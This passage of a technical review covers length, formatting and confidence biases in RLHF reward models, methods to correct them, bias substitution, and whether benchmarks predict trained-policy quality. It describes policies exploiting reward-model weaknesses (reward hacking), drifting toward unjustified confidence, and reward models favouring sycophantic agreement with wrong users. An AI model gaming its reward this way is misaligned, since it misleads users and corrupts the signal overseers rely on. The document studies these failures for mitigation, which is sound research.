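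Suppose 40% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones have bold text, independently of each other. Among the original pairs in which only one response has bold, the chosen response is the one with bold 73% of the time. In the eight extra pairs with one borrowed response, each side has bold 30% of the time on average, so bold doesn't predict the label. Adding these pairs to the original lowers the 73% to 53%.

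Most of the extra pairs are too easy, because an answer about tax is obviously wrong for a question about baking. Liu and colleagues therefore sampled half of them at random and kept only the pairs on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This increased the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. On average, chosen responses were longer than rejected ones in the original data but slightly shorter in the enlarged set.

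The paper's formal argument that the extra pairs remove the influence of surface features has a gap, because the original pairs are still in the data with their imbalance. A reward model could get the extra pairs right by checking which response fits the prompt, and still rely on bold text when both fit, as nearly all responses do during policy training.

The experiments are more persuasive. In one, the researchers added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. They then added the same opening at random to some of a policy's candidate answers and ran best-of-n. The reward model trained with borrowed responses selected answers with that opening less often than the ordinary reward model did.

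RRM also raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain was in the hard chat category, which rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that surface features matter less in maths and code, where developers can check answers directly.

To test the effect on a policy, they sampled five answers per prompt from Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, used each reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained a policy on each set of pairs with DPO. The policy trained with RRM had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 33.5% for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. Without the adjustment, its win rate was 43.3%, only two points higher than the other policy's, but its answers were 29% shorter. It scored 8.31 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, compared with 7.27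 for the other policy.

### Fitting a curve instead of a straight line

ODIN's training term measures only the linear relationship between length and score. If answers of 50, 100 and 150 tokens score 0, 1 and 0, their correlation is zero, even though length completely determines the score. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* addresses this with a method called FiMi-RM.

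The method starts with an ordinary, biased reward model. A second, small network then learns to predict that model's score from the response's length alone. After that, training alternates between the two every eight steps. The reward model learns to fit the preference pairs while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions, and the small network learns whatever relationship remains between the scores and length.

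The fitted curve was nearly straight up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases sloped slightly downward. A fixed penalty per token would therefore correct too little for short answers or too much for long ones.

With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, FiMi-RM was more accurate than the ordinary model on held-out pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset when the chosen response was shorter (65.7% compared with 56.9%), but less accurate when it was longer (73.6% compared with 80.7%). These differences nearly cancelled out, so they barely show in overall accuracy, which was 69.8% for FiMi-RM and 70.1% for the ordinary model.

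This paper and the one by Liu and colleagues also tested ODIN. The table shows the results for policies trained with DPO. Win rates in the first group are against GPT-4, and those in the other two groups are against the starting policy, so only comparisons within a group are meaningful.

| Policy and reward model | Win rate, adjusted for length | Win rate, unadjusted | Length compared with ordinary reward model |
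|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | |
| Gemma 2, ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | −35% |
| Gemma 2, RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | −29% |
| Qwen2.5, ordinary | 58.6% | 61.7% | |
| Qwen2.5, ODIN | 58.9% | 63.2% | −4% |
| Qwen2.5, FiMi-RM | 62.2% | 67.3% | −31% |
| Gemma 2 (FiMi-RM paper), ordinary | 57.4% | 59.8% | |
| Gemma 2 (FiMi-RM paper), ODIN | 58.0% | 61.2% | −20% |
| Gemma 2 (FiMi-RM paper), FiMi-RM | 59.5% | 61.6% | −29% |

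ODIN gained almost 15 points in the first group and less than one in the others. One likely reason is that the FiMi-RM experiments had each reward model relabel 8,000 existing pairs instead of using the policy's own answers, so two reward models that agreed on most pairs produced nearly the same training data for the policy. Both teams also trained their own versions of ODIN, and only the RRM team included one of ODIN's developers.

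The FiMi-RM policies also scored higher on MT-Bench and on an instruction-following test. The paper avoided PPO because it takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to settings, so we don't know how the corrected reward model would hold up under longer optimisation. The paper acknowledges that people may sometimes want longer answers, and a correlation of exactly zero would then be the wrong target. Bu and colleagues' adaptive correction is based on that possibility.

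### Removing a direction from a finished reward model

These three methods require training a reward model. Fein and colleagues developed a correction for existing ones. They ran each reward model on pairs of correct answers, one wordy and one concise, and recorded its internal values at the last real token. Subtracting the average for concise answers from the average for wordy ones gives a direction, p, scaled to length 1. For a new response with internal values h, they compute

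corrected h = h − α × (p · h) × p

where p · h measures how far the response lies along the direction, and α is the strength of the correction, usually 1. The output layer then produces a score from the corrected values.

If the output layer is linear with weights w, the correction subtracts α × (p · h) × (w · p) from the score. With α = 1, for example, a response that lies 3 units along the direction loses 1.5 points if the output layer gives each unit half a point. If the reward model penalises wordiness, w · p is negative and the response gains points. The same procedure can therefore correct DeBERTa's bias towards long answers and newer models' bias against them. In both cases it narrowed the gap in accuracy between concise and wordy answers to maths questions.

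Fein and colleagues tested the effect on a policy's output only with best-of-n. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average absolute correlation between score and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-adjusted win rate rose for four of the five reward models. On maths questions, the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 0.8 points. The correction didn't fully transfer between tasks, so the researchers derived a new direction for AlpacaEval from other AlpacaEval prompts.

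This method didn't fix some biases. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models favored that answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement reduced this but also did harm, such as lowering agreement with users who were right.

Full removal can also destroy useful information. The researchers measured the correlation between each reward model's preference for statements of high confidence over low confidence and whether it had picked the right answer. Fully removing the directions for stated confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing them at half strength did not affect Skywork-Llama-8B.

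Two other methods from 2026, *DynaCF* and a correction that Shinoda and colleagues apply when scoring, address other surface features as well as length. The wider scope makes sense because the most accurate reward model Shinoda and colleagues tested had almost no length bias but was still biased towards bold text.

### Exchanging one bias for another

The main challenge to these methods comes from *Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares three authors with Fein and colleagues' paper. It argues that because features are correlated, removing the reward for one can push the policy towards another. It calls a feature spurious if it adds no information about the true quality of the test responses once the other features are known. A single-axis mitigation is a change that makes the reward model's scores depend less on one chosen feature, as measured on those responses.

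The paper classifies the outcome by comparing two policies, one trained with the original reward model and one with the corrected version.

| Change in true reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| No change | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

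A small calculation shows how substitution can happen without any change in how the reward model treats the second feature. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point per standard deviation of length and 0.5 per standard deviation of confident wording. If both features are normally distributed under the starting policy, with a correlation of ρ, the KL-penalised optimum shifts them by

length: (1 + 0.5ρ) / β

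confidence: (0.5 + ρ) / β

in standard deviations. Removing the reward for length leaves shifts of 0.5ρ/β and 0.5/β. The table gives the results for β = 1 and two starting policies. The first hedges more when it writes more, and the second sounds more confident.

| | Longer answers hedge more (ρ = −0.5) | Longer answers sound surer (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in length, original reward | +0.75 | +1.25 |
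| Shift in length, corrected reward | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Shift in confidence, original reward | 0 | +1.00 |
| Shift in confidence, corrected reward | +0.50 | +0.50 |

With the first policy, longer answers contained more hedging, so the reward for length had been holding confidence down. Removing that reward lets the reward for confidence take full effect. With the second policy, the same change reduces both length and confidence. If unjustified confidence makes answers worse and length makes no difference, the change harms the first policy and helps the second.

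*Reward Bias Substitution* reports something similar in a real training run. The researchers trained Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with GRPO for 600 steps, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and a KL coefficient of 0.02. They subtracted a length penalty from the score:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The experiments used values of 0, 4 and 8 for λ, with four random seeds for each. As the penalty increased, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. Average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer came with higher stated confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change.

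Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the levels of the untrained policy, so the penalty, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the damage. The proposed explanation is that discouraging length also discourages hedging, and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models, including the one in this experiment, scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it came with a note of uncertainty.

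Sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training runs, although the paper gives a reason to expect it might. Eight language models wrote 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. After controlling for the model and the prompt, replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. Pressure towards shorter answers could therefore favour endorsement in some settings.

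### Why the usual tests can miss it

The paper's central theorem covers accuracy, correlation with length and any other measure calculated on a fixed set of responses from the original score, the corrected score, the features and the true reward. The proof holds these data constant and constructs four starting policies. Training with the corrected reward model produces a different outcome for each policy: successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. Since the data are identical in all four cases, no measure calculated from them can distinguish the outcomes. The calculation above shows the same thing on a smaller scale, with two starting policies.

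A second theorem shows that measurements on the trained policies' responses are enough to tell the outcomes apart. The developer needs the change in true reward and in each spurious feature between the policy trained with the original reward model and the one trained with the corrected model. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions of the outcomes, but it is useful as a list of what to measure. The paper recommends using best-of-n or a short training run with at least two starting policies from different model families, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

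It also recommends reporting how much the correction changes the spread of the scores. A correction that shrinks the scores can restrain the policy much as a stronger KL penalty would, so some of the apparent gain from removing a bias could come from weaker optimisation. This concern applies to PPO when the developer doesn't rescale the rewards, but not to standard GRPO, which divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, or to the tests of RRM, FiMi-RM and Fein and colleagues' method, which used only the order of the scores.

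To see whether published corrections have this problem, the researchers tested two of them with five reward models and best-of-n. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, which subtracts an estimate of the effect of length, appeared to work very well when they pooled AlpacaEval responses to all prompts, cutting the average absolute correlation with length from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three had a stronger length preference than before. Length-adjusted win rates fell for two reward models and rose for two. On maths questions, the answers selected by one reward model became 3.6 points less accurate. Fein and colleagues' correction did better, with gains for four of the five reward models.

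The paper also surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases of this kind. Five showed true reward falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the new tests. Twelve others reported better policies but didn't report how other spurious features had changed. The remaining 13 didn't measure true reward in a policy. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's own answers, so the paper concludes that none gave enough evidence to establish successful mitigation by its strict definition.

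### How much the challenge proves

The survey's verdict is narrower than it may sound, because a study meets its standard only by showing both that true reward rose and that no other spurious feature changed. A policy with better answers and slightly more bold text would count as a contaminated success, though many developers would accept that result. No study can check every feature, and the survey acknowledges that even its own procedure could show only that no substitution had occurred among the features measured.

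The impossibility theorem also shows what can happen without estimating how often it does. It assumes the test responses come from a different source than the starting policy, as they usually do in public benchmarks. If they came from the starting policy and the true reward were known, one could in principle calculate the result at the optimum by weighting each response by exp(score/β). With realistic samples this would work only for light optimisation, because with stronger optimisation the estimate would soon depend on a few very rare responses.

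The GRPO experiment is harder to apply to ODIN, RRM and FiMi-RM. It used one small policy and one reward model, and it added a fixed penalty instead of estimating and removing a bias. The reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, probably had little length bias to remove. Its developers had curated the training data to avoid a preference for long answers, and in Fein and colleagues' maths test it chose correct answers more often when they were concise. A large penalty could easily have replaced a weak preference for long answers with a strong preference for short ones. A penalty more than twice the size needed to cancel the original preference would not count as a mitigation under the paper's definition, which requires the dependence on length to become weaker.

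The penalty was much stronger than needed to neutralise a mild bias. At λ = 8, an answer that is 50 tokens shorter gains 4 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 4-point lead means a 98% chance that an annotator would prefer the answer.

The experiment also doesn't show that the extra confidence caused the fall in accuracy. A policy penalized for length may leave out facts or steps that would have helped it answer correctly. Its answers would then get worse even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's scores. This would still be harmful substitution by the paper's definitions, because accuracy fell and confidence rose, but the remedy would be a smaller length penalty rather than a correction for confidence. Training a policy with the length penalty and no reward model would help separate the two explanations.

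A further reply in defense of the retraining methods is that their corrected reward models still learn from preference pairs, so they can give more weight to whatever else predicts the labels, including real quality. In ODIN, the discarded length score has already absorbed some of the imbalance, which should reduce reliance on stand-ins for length, such as the number of paragraphs. RRM's borrowed responses make many surface features less predictive of the labels, not just one. In the published comparisons, these methods usually produced better policies than ordinary reward models did.

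Those results are substantial evidence, but most are win rates from language-model judges. GPT-4 Turbo preferred bold text in nearly 90% of Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs, so a policy that wrote less but used more formatting could raise its win rate with such a judge. Adjusting for length wouldn't reveal that formatting caused the gain. ODIN's benchmark results are more independent, but its TruthfulQA score came from multiple-choice questions, and in the GRPO experiment multiple-choice accuracy held steady while free-form accuracy collapsed.

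Fein and colleagues' method could test the proposed mechanism fairly directly. They removed the directions for length, uncertainty and answer position together, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 69.3%, the same as after removing length alone. If training a policy against the resulting reward model shortened its answers without making them more confident, that would support the idea that the reward model's penalty on hedging causes the substitution. If confidence rose and accuracy fell anyway, the pressure for brevity would be the more likely cause.

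## Whether any test before training predicts the result

The surest way to compare reward models is to train a policy with each one and compare the policies. This is slow and expensive, so developers want a test that predicts the outcome. Some researchers think a better benchmark could do this, with harder questions, more realistic responses or a measure other than accuracy. Others think developers can only find out by training the policies. The theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* supports this second view, because it shows that no test on a fixed set of responses can guarantee the outcome. But a benchmark might still predict most outcomes in practice. Several teams have checked this by training policies with reward models that they had also benchmarked.

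### Nine policies judged by people

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes for both the benchmark and the final comparison. Seven of the 12 metrics in their benchmark, PPE, use 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena. These seven include accuracy on individual pairs and how closely a reward model's ranking of 20 chatbots matches the voters' ranking. The other five use questions with checkable answers in subjects such as maths and coding, with 32 responses from the same language model to each question.

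The team then chose nine popular reward models with high scores on RewardBench and used each to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with DPO. Llama wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a response picked at random from the ranking became the rejected one. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the nine trained policies and three untrained models.

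The table shows each policy's score from those votes alongside two of its reward model's results on the earlier votes. The last row is for a rule that always picks the longer response.

| Reward model | Policy's score | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy when the shorter response won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-70B | 1216 | 66.6% | 55.8% |
| Athene-8B | 1209 | 64.6% | 54.0% |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 62.1% | 45.8% |
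| OffsetBias-8B | 1200 | 59.1% | 54.0% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 | 60.6% | 56.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B | 1176 | 62.4% | 54.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-27B | 1173 | 56.6% | 54.5% |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 61.0% | 52.4% |
| Nemotron-340B | 1172 | 59.3% | 62.7% |
| Longer response | | 59.8% | 6.1% |

Llama scored 1178 before this training, so four of the nine reward models produced policies that voters liked no better than the original. The best policy scored 38 points higher than the original, so on the site's usual scale it would win about 55% of votes against it.

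Accuracy on individual votes was the best predictor of these scores, and Frick and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the outcome. How well a reward model ranked the 20 chatbots barely predicted the scores. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-27B came closest of the nine reward models to the voters' ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But it had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs, and the language model trained with it finished near the bottom. Errors on single responses can cancel out over hundreds of comparisons between two chatbots, but training uses the reward model's judgement of each response.

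Reward models that scored higher on the original RewardBench tended to produce language models that did worse with voters. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the outcome slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

Nine reward models are too few for any of these correlations to be precise. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.77 among nine models is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. Removing the two Athene models, which share four developers with the benchmark, also lowers the correlation in the table between overall accuracy and the policy's score from 0.71 to 0.28.

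The policies also had little opportunity to exploit a reward model's mistakes, because DPO trained them only on responses from the original Llama. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model.

### Similar PPO results from very different scores

*RewardBench 2* compared reward models' scores on its benchmark with their results in both best-of-n and PPO. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The subjects include factual accuracy, maths, safety and following precise instructions.

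The benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. The researchers had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses on seven tests, and each model's average result correlated with its benchmark score at 0.87. They generated the responses with Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Stronger models answered so many questions correctly that the choice of response mattered less.

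They then trained the same model with PPO, using 17 of the reward models. It started with an average of 54.1 over nine tests.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tulu, trained on similar prompts to the policy | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three deliberately bad ones, built from Tulu | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
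| Three built from Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two built from Tulu, trained on different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Among the nine reward models in the first row, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.26. Adding the three that the researchers deliberately trained on flipped preferences raises it to 0.88. The high correlation across all twelve therefore comes from those three, and the benchmark does not help in choosing among the other nine.

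The reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and selected the best responses in best-of-16, but under PPO they gave the worst results apart from the deliberately bad ones. The highest-scoring one raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. The poor PPO results are surprising because Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same base model and differ only in their later training. Repeating these runs with a weaker KL penalty did not remove the gap.

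The cause isn't clear. The researchers found that reward models slightly favour responses from the language model they were built from, but didn't show that this explains the PPO results. Other benchmarks had the same problem, with the three Llama-based reward models also scoring highest of the 17 on both RewardBench and RM-Bench. *RewardBench 2* therefore advises developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of using the finished reward model.

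The PPO results come from each policy's best checkpoint across several training settings, so they show how good a policy can become with a given reward model if the developer stops training at the right time. Two reward models could produce policies with the same peak performance but differ in how soon and how far those policies decline afterwards, and this experiment wouldn't reveal the difference.

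### Checking the reasons as well as the choice

Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, write an assessment of two responses before choosing between them. They can choose the right response for a bad reason. For example, one might choose a kind reply to someone upset about a failed presentation only because the reply has a bulleted list. An accuracy test would count that choice as correct, but a policy trained on such choices could learn to write lists.

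Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, built a score that checks for this. For each preference pair, Google's Gemini 3 Pro first writes a reference explanation of why the chosen response is better, either from the label alone or by combining human reviewers' comments. The reward model then writes its own assessment and makes its choice. Finally, Gemini picks out the decisive points in the reference explanation and checks whether the reward model's assessment identifies them. The reward model gets credit only if both its choice and its reasons pass, so

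fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − share of correct choices with wrong reasons)

The researchers compared RRM-32B, a specialised reward model, with Qwen3-14B, a general language model used as a judge. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, RRM-32B was 74.7% accurate and Qwen3-14B 74.1%. But 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices were made for the wrong reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Their fidelity scores, which measure the share of all choices that were correct for the right reasons, were therefore 30.6% and 44.5%. When the two models were used to train separate 8-billion-parameter Qwen policies, the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of maths, science, coding, instruction following and conversation, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

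Across all the trained policies, accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with average test results, depending on the benchmark. The fidelity score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96.

These correlations seem to be based on only seven reward models. Lai and colleagues don't give the number, but their published correlations are consistent with using RRM-32B and the six other models for which they list policy results. Without RRM-32B, the correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the fidelity score. The fidelity score still has the higher correlations, but RRM-32B accounts for most of accuracy's apparent failure.

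The fidelity score was also less reliable for smaller differences. Training Qwen3-14B to choose the right label, without checking its reasons, lowered its fidelity score on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the policy trained with it averaged slightly higher than before, at 59.4 instead of 59.1. Two of the other reward models had been trained to give reasons that matched Gemini's, and each produced the best policy for its size. This supports checking reasons during training, but it also means the correlation depends partly on models designed to do well on the fidelity score.

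Gemini generates the reference reasons and checks whether the reward model's reasons match them, so a reward model could lose credit for a valid reason that isn't among Gemini's. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it minor, since other advanced models' reasons usually matched Gemini's.

The fidelity score doesn't apply to an ordinary reward model, because such a model doesn't output reasons. The closest substitute is to change one feature of a response and see whether the reward changes.

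### Tests for particular weaknesses

RM-Bench uses this approach for style, with plainer and richer versions of good and bad answers. In its hard subset, the worse answer has the richer style.

Suppose a reward model always scores correct answers 1 point higher than incorrect ones and adds 1.5 points for a richer style, though real reward models are less consistent. It ranks a pair correctly when the styles match or the correct answer has the richer style. When the incorrect answer has the richer style, that answer scores half a point higher, so the model gets the pair wrong. If each of these three kinds makes up a third of the pairs, overall accuracy is a respectable 67%, but accuracy on the third kind, the hard subset, is zero.

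A poor result on the hard subset is good evidence of a bias, but it doesn't mean the reward model will train an unpopular policy. Frick and colleagues' results for pairs in which the shorter response won provide a rough comparison. The correlation between accuracy on these pairs and the trained policy's score is −0.36, or −0.37 after adjusting the votes for style. InternLM2-7B did worse than guessing on these pairs but its policy came third, while Nemotron-340B did best and its policy came last.

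Most of that negative correlation comes from those two reward models, so it isn't evidence that length bias helps. One round of DPO may also be too mild for length bias to do much harm. Still, developers shouldn't choose a reward model on this figure alone.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests another possible weakness, whether a reward model can recognise what a particular user wants. Each question has two well-written responses, only one of which meets the user's own criteria. Ma, Gao and colleagues then used six reward models to train a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with PPO and to select the best of 16 responses. A larger language model judged the results against the same criteria.

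The benchmark's rank correlation with the results was only 0.37 for PPO and 0.26 for best-of-16, although Ma and colleagues call it highly predictive. With six reward models, a random ranking would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues argue that their rankings are reliable because they calculated every accuracy figure from about a thousand pairs in each subject. Using that many pairs makes each reward model's accuracy more certain, but the correlation still compares only six reward models. The benchmark did outperform two earlier personalised ones, whose correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.14.

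### Why tool calls look easier

The strongest evidence for benchmarks comes from tasks in which a language model calls a tool, such as a search function or a calendar. *ToolRM* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.84 between reward models' benchmark scores and their best-of-n results on such tasks.

That paper doesn't establish why, but there are several likely reasons. A tool call is usually short and has a fixed structure, so it can't gain much from extra length, headings or a confident tone. A program can often check whether the call is correct, so the benchmark and the final test can use nearly the same definition of quality. Extra length can even be a disadvantage when answers are checkable. In Frick and colleagues' coding tasks, the longer response was the correct one only 31% of the time.

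Using best-of-n probably matters at least as much. *RewardBench 2* found a similar correlation, 0.87, on a mixture of maths, coding, factual questions and chat, so a high correlation doesn't require tool calls. Best-of-16 moves the output at most about 1.8 nats from the starting policy, whereas PPO can move it much further and teach the policy to produce responses unlike any in the benchmark. Measuring the correlation for tool calls under PPO would better test whether the task itself makes prediction easier.

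### A checking procedure

None of these benchmarks can replace a training run, but a developer can find many faults before starting one. Once the padding test has ruled out a coding error, the developer can run the following checks, listed in increasing order of the resources they need.

1. **Compare accuracy with a rule that always picks the longer response.** Frick and colleagues included this baseline, and at 59.8% it beat three of their nine reward models. One of the three, OffsetBias-8B, still trained the fourth-best policy, so falling below the baseline is no reason to reject a reward model. It does mean that the accuracy figure alone is no evidence that the model has learned anything more useful than length.

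2. **Report accuracy separately for pairs in which the better answer is shorter.** Frick and colleagues' results show why a developer should look for bias in both directions. InternLM2-7B was much less accurate on these pairs than overall, which suggests a preference for long answers. Nemotron-340B was more accurate on them than overall, which suggests a mild preference for short ones. As an inference from the votes on their policies, this check is better for finding a bias to investigate than for ranking reward models.

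3. **Remove the formatting from some responses and score them again.** This follows Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs. The developer should record how much the score changes, as well as which version wins. A sensible comparison, again an inference, is the usual gap between two of the policy's own responses to the same prompt. If removing bold text changes the score by more than that gap, the policy has a strong incentive to use bold.

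4. **Run best-of-n on the policy's own responses.** The developer should increase n in steps and measure quality with checkable answers or a judge that played no part in training the reward model. Frick and colleagues did this up to n = 32. With responses from Claude 3 Haiku, InternLM2-7B's average result over five kinds of task peaked at 0.57 and ended at 0.46. A fall like this shows that the reward model gives its highest scores to some bad responses. If quality doesn't fall, the reward model may still fail under PPO, as the Llama-based models in *RewardBench 2* did.

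5. **Track length, formatting and an independent judge during a short training run.** The reward can't serve as the warning sign, since it rose in both of Lai and colleagues' runs. *Reward Bias Substitution* adds stated confidence and sycophancy to the list. As an inference from earlier results, people should also read a sample of the outputs, because the judge may itself favour formatting, and checkable questions should supplement the judge where possible. If quality falls at two or three checks in a row while the reward rises, the developer should stop and go back to the best earlier checkpoint.
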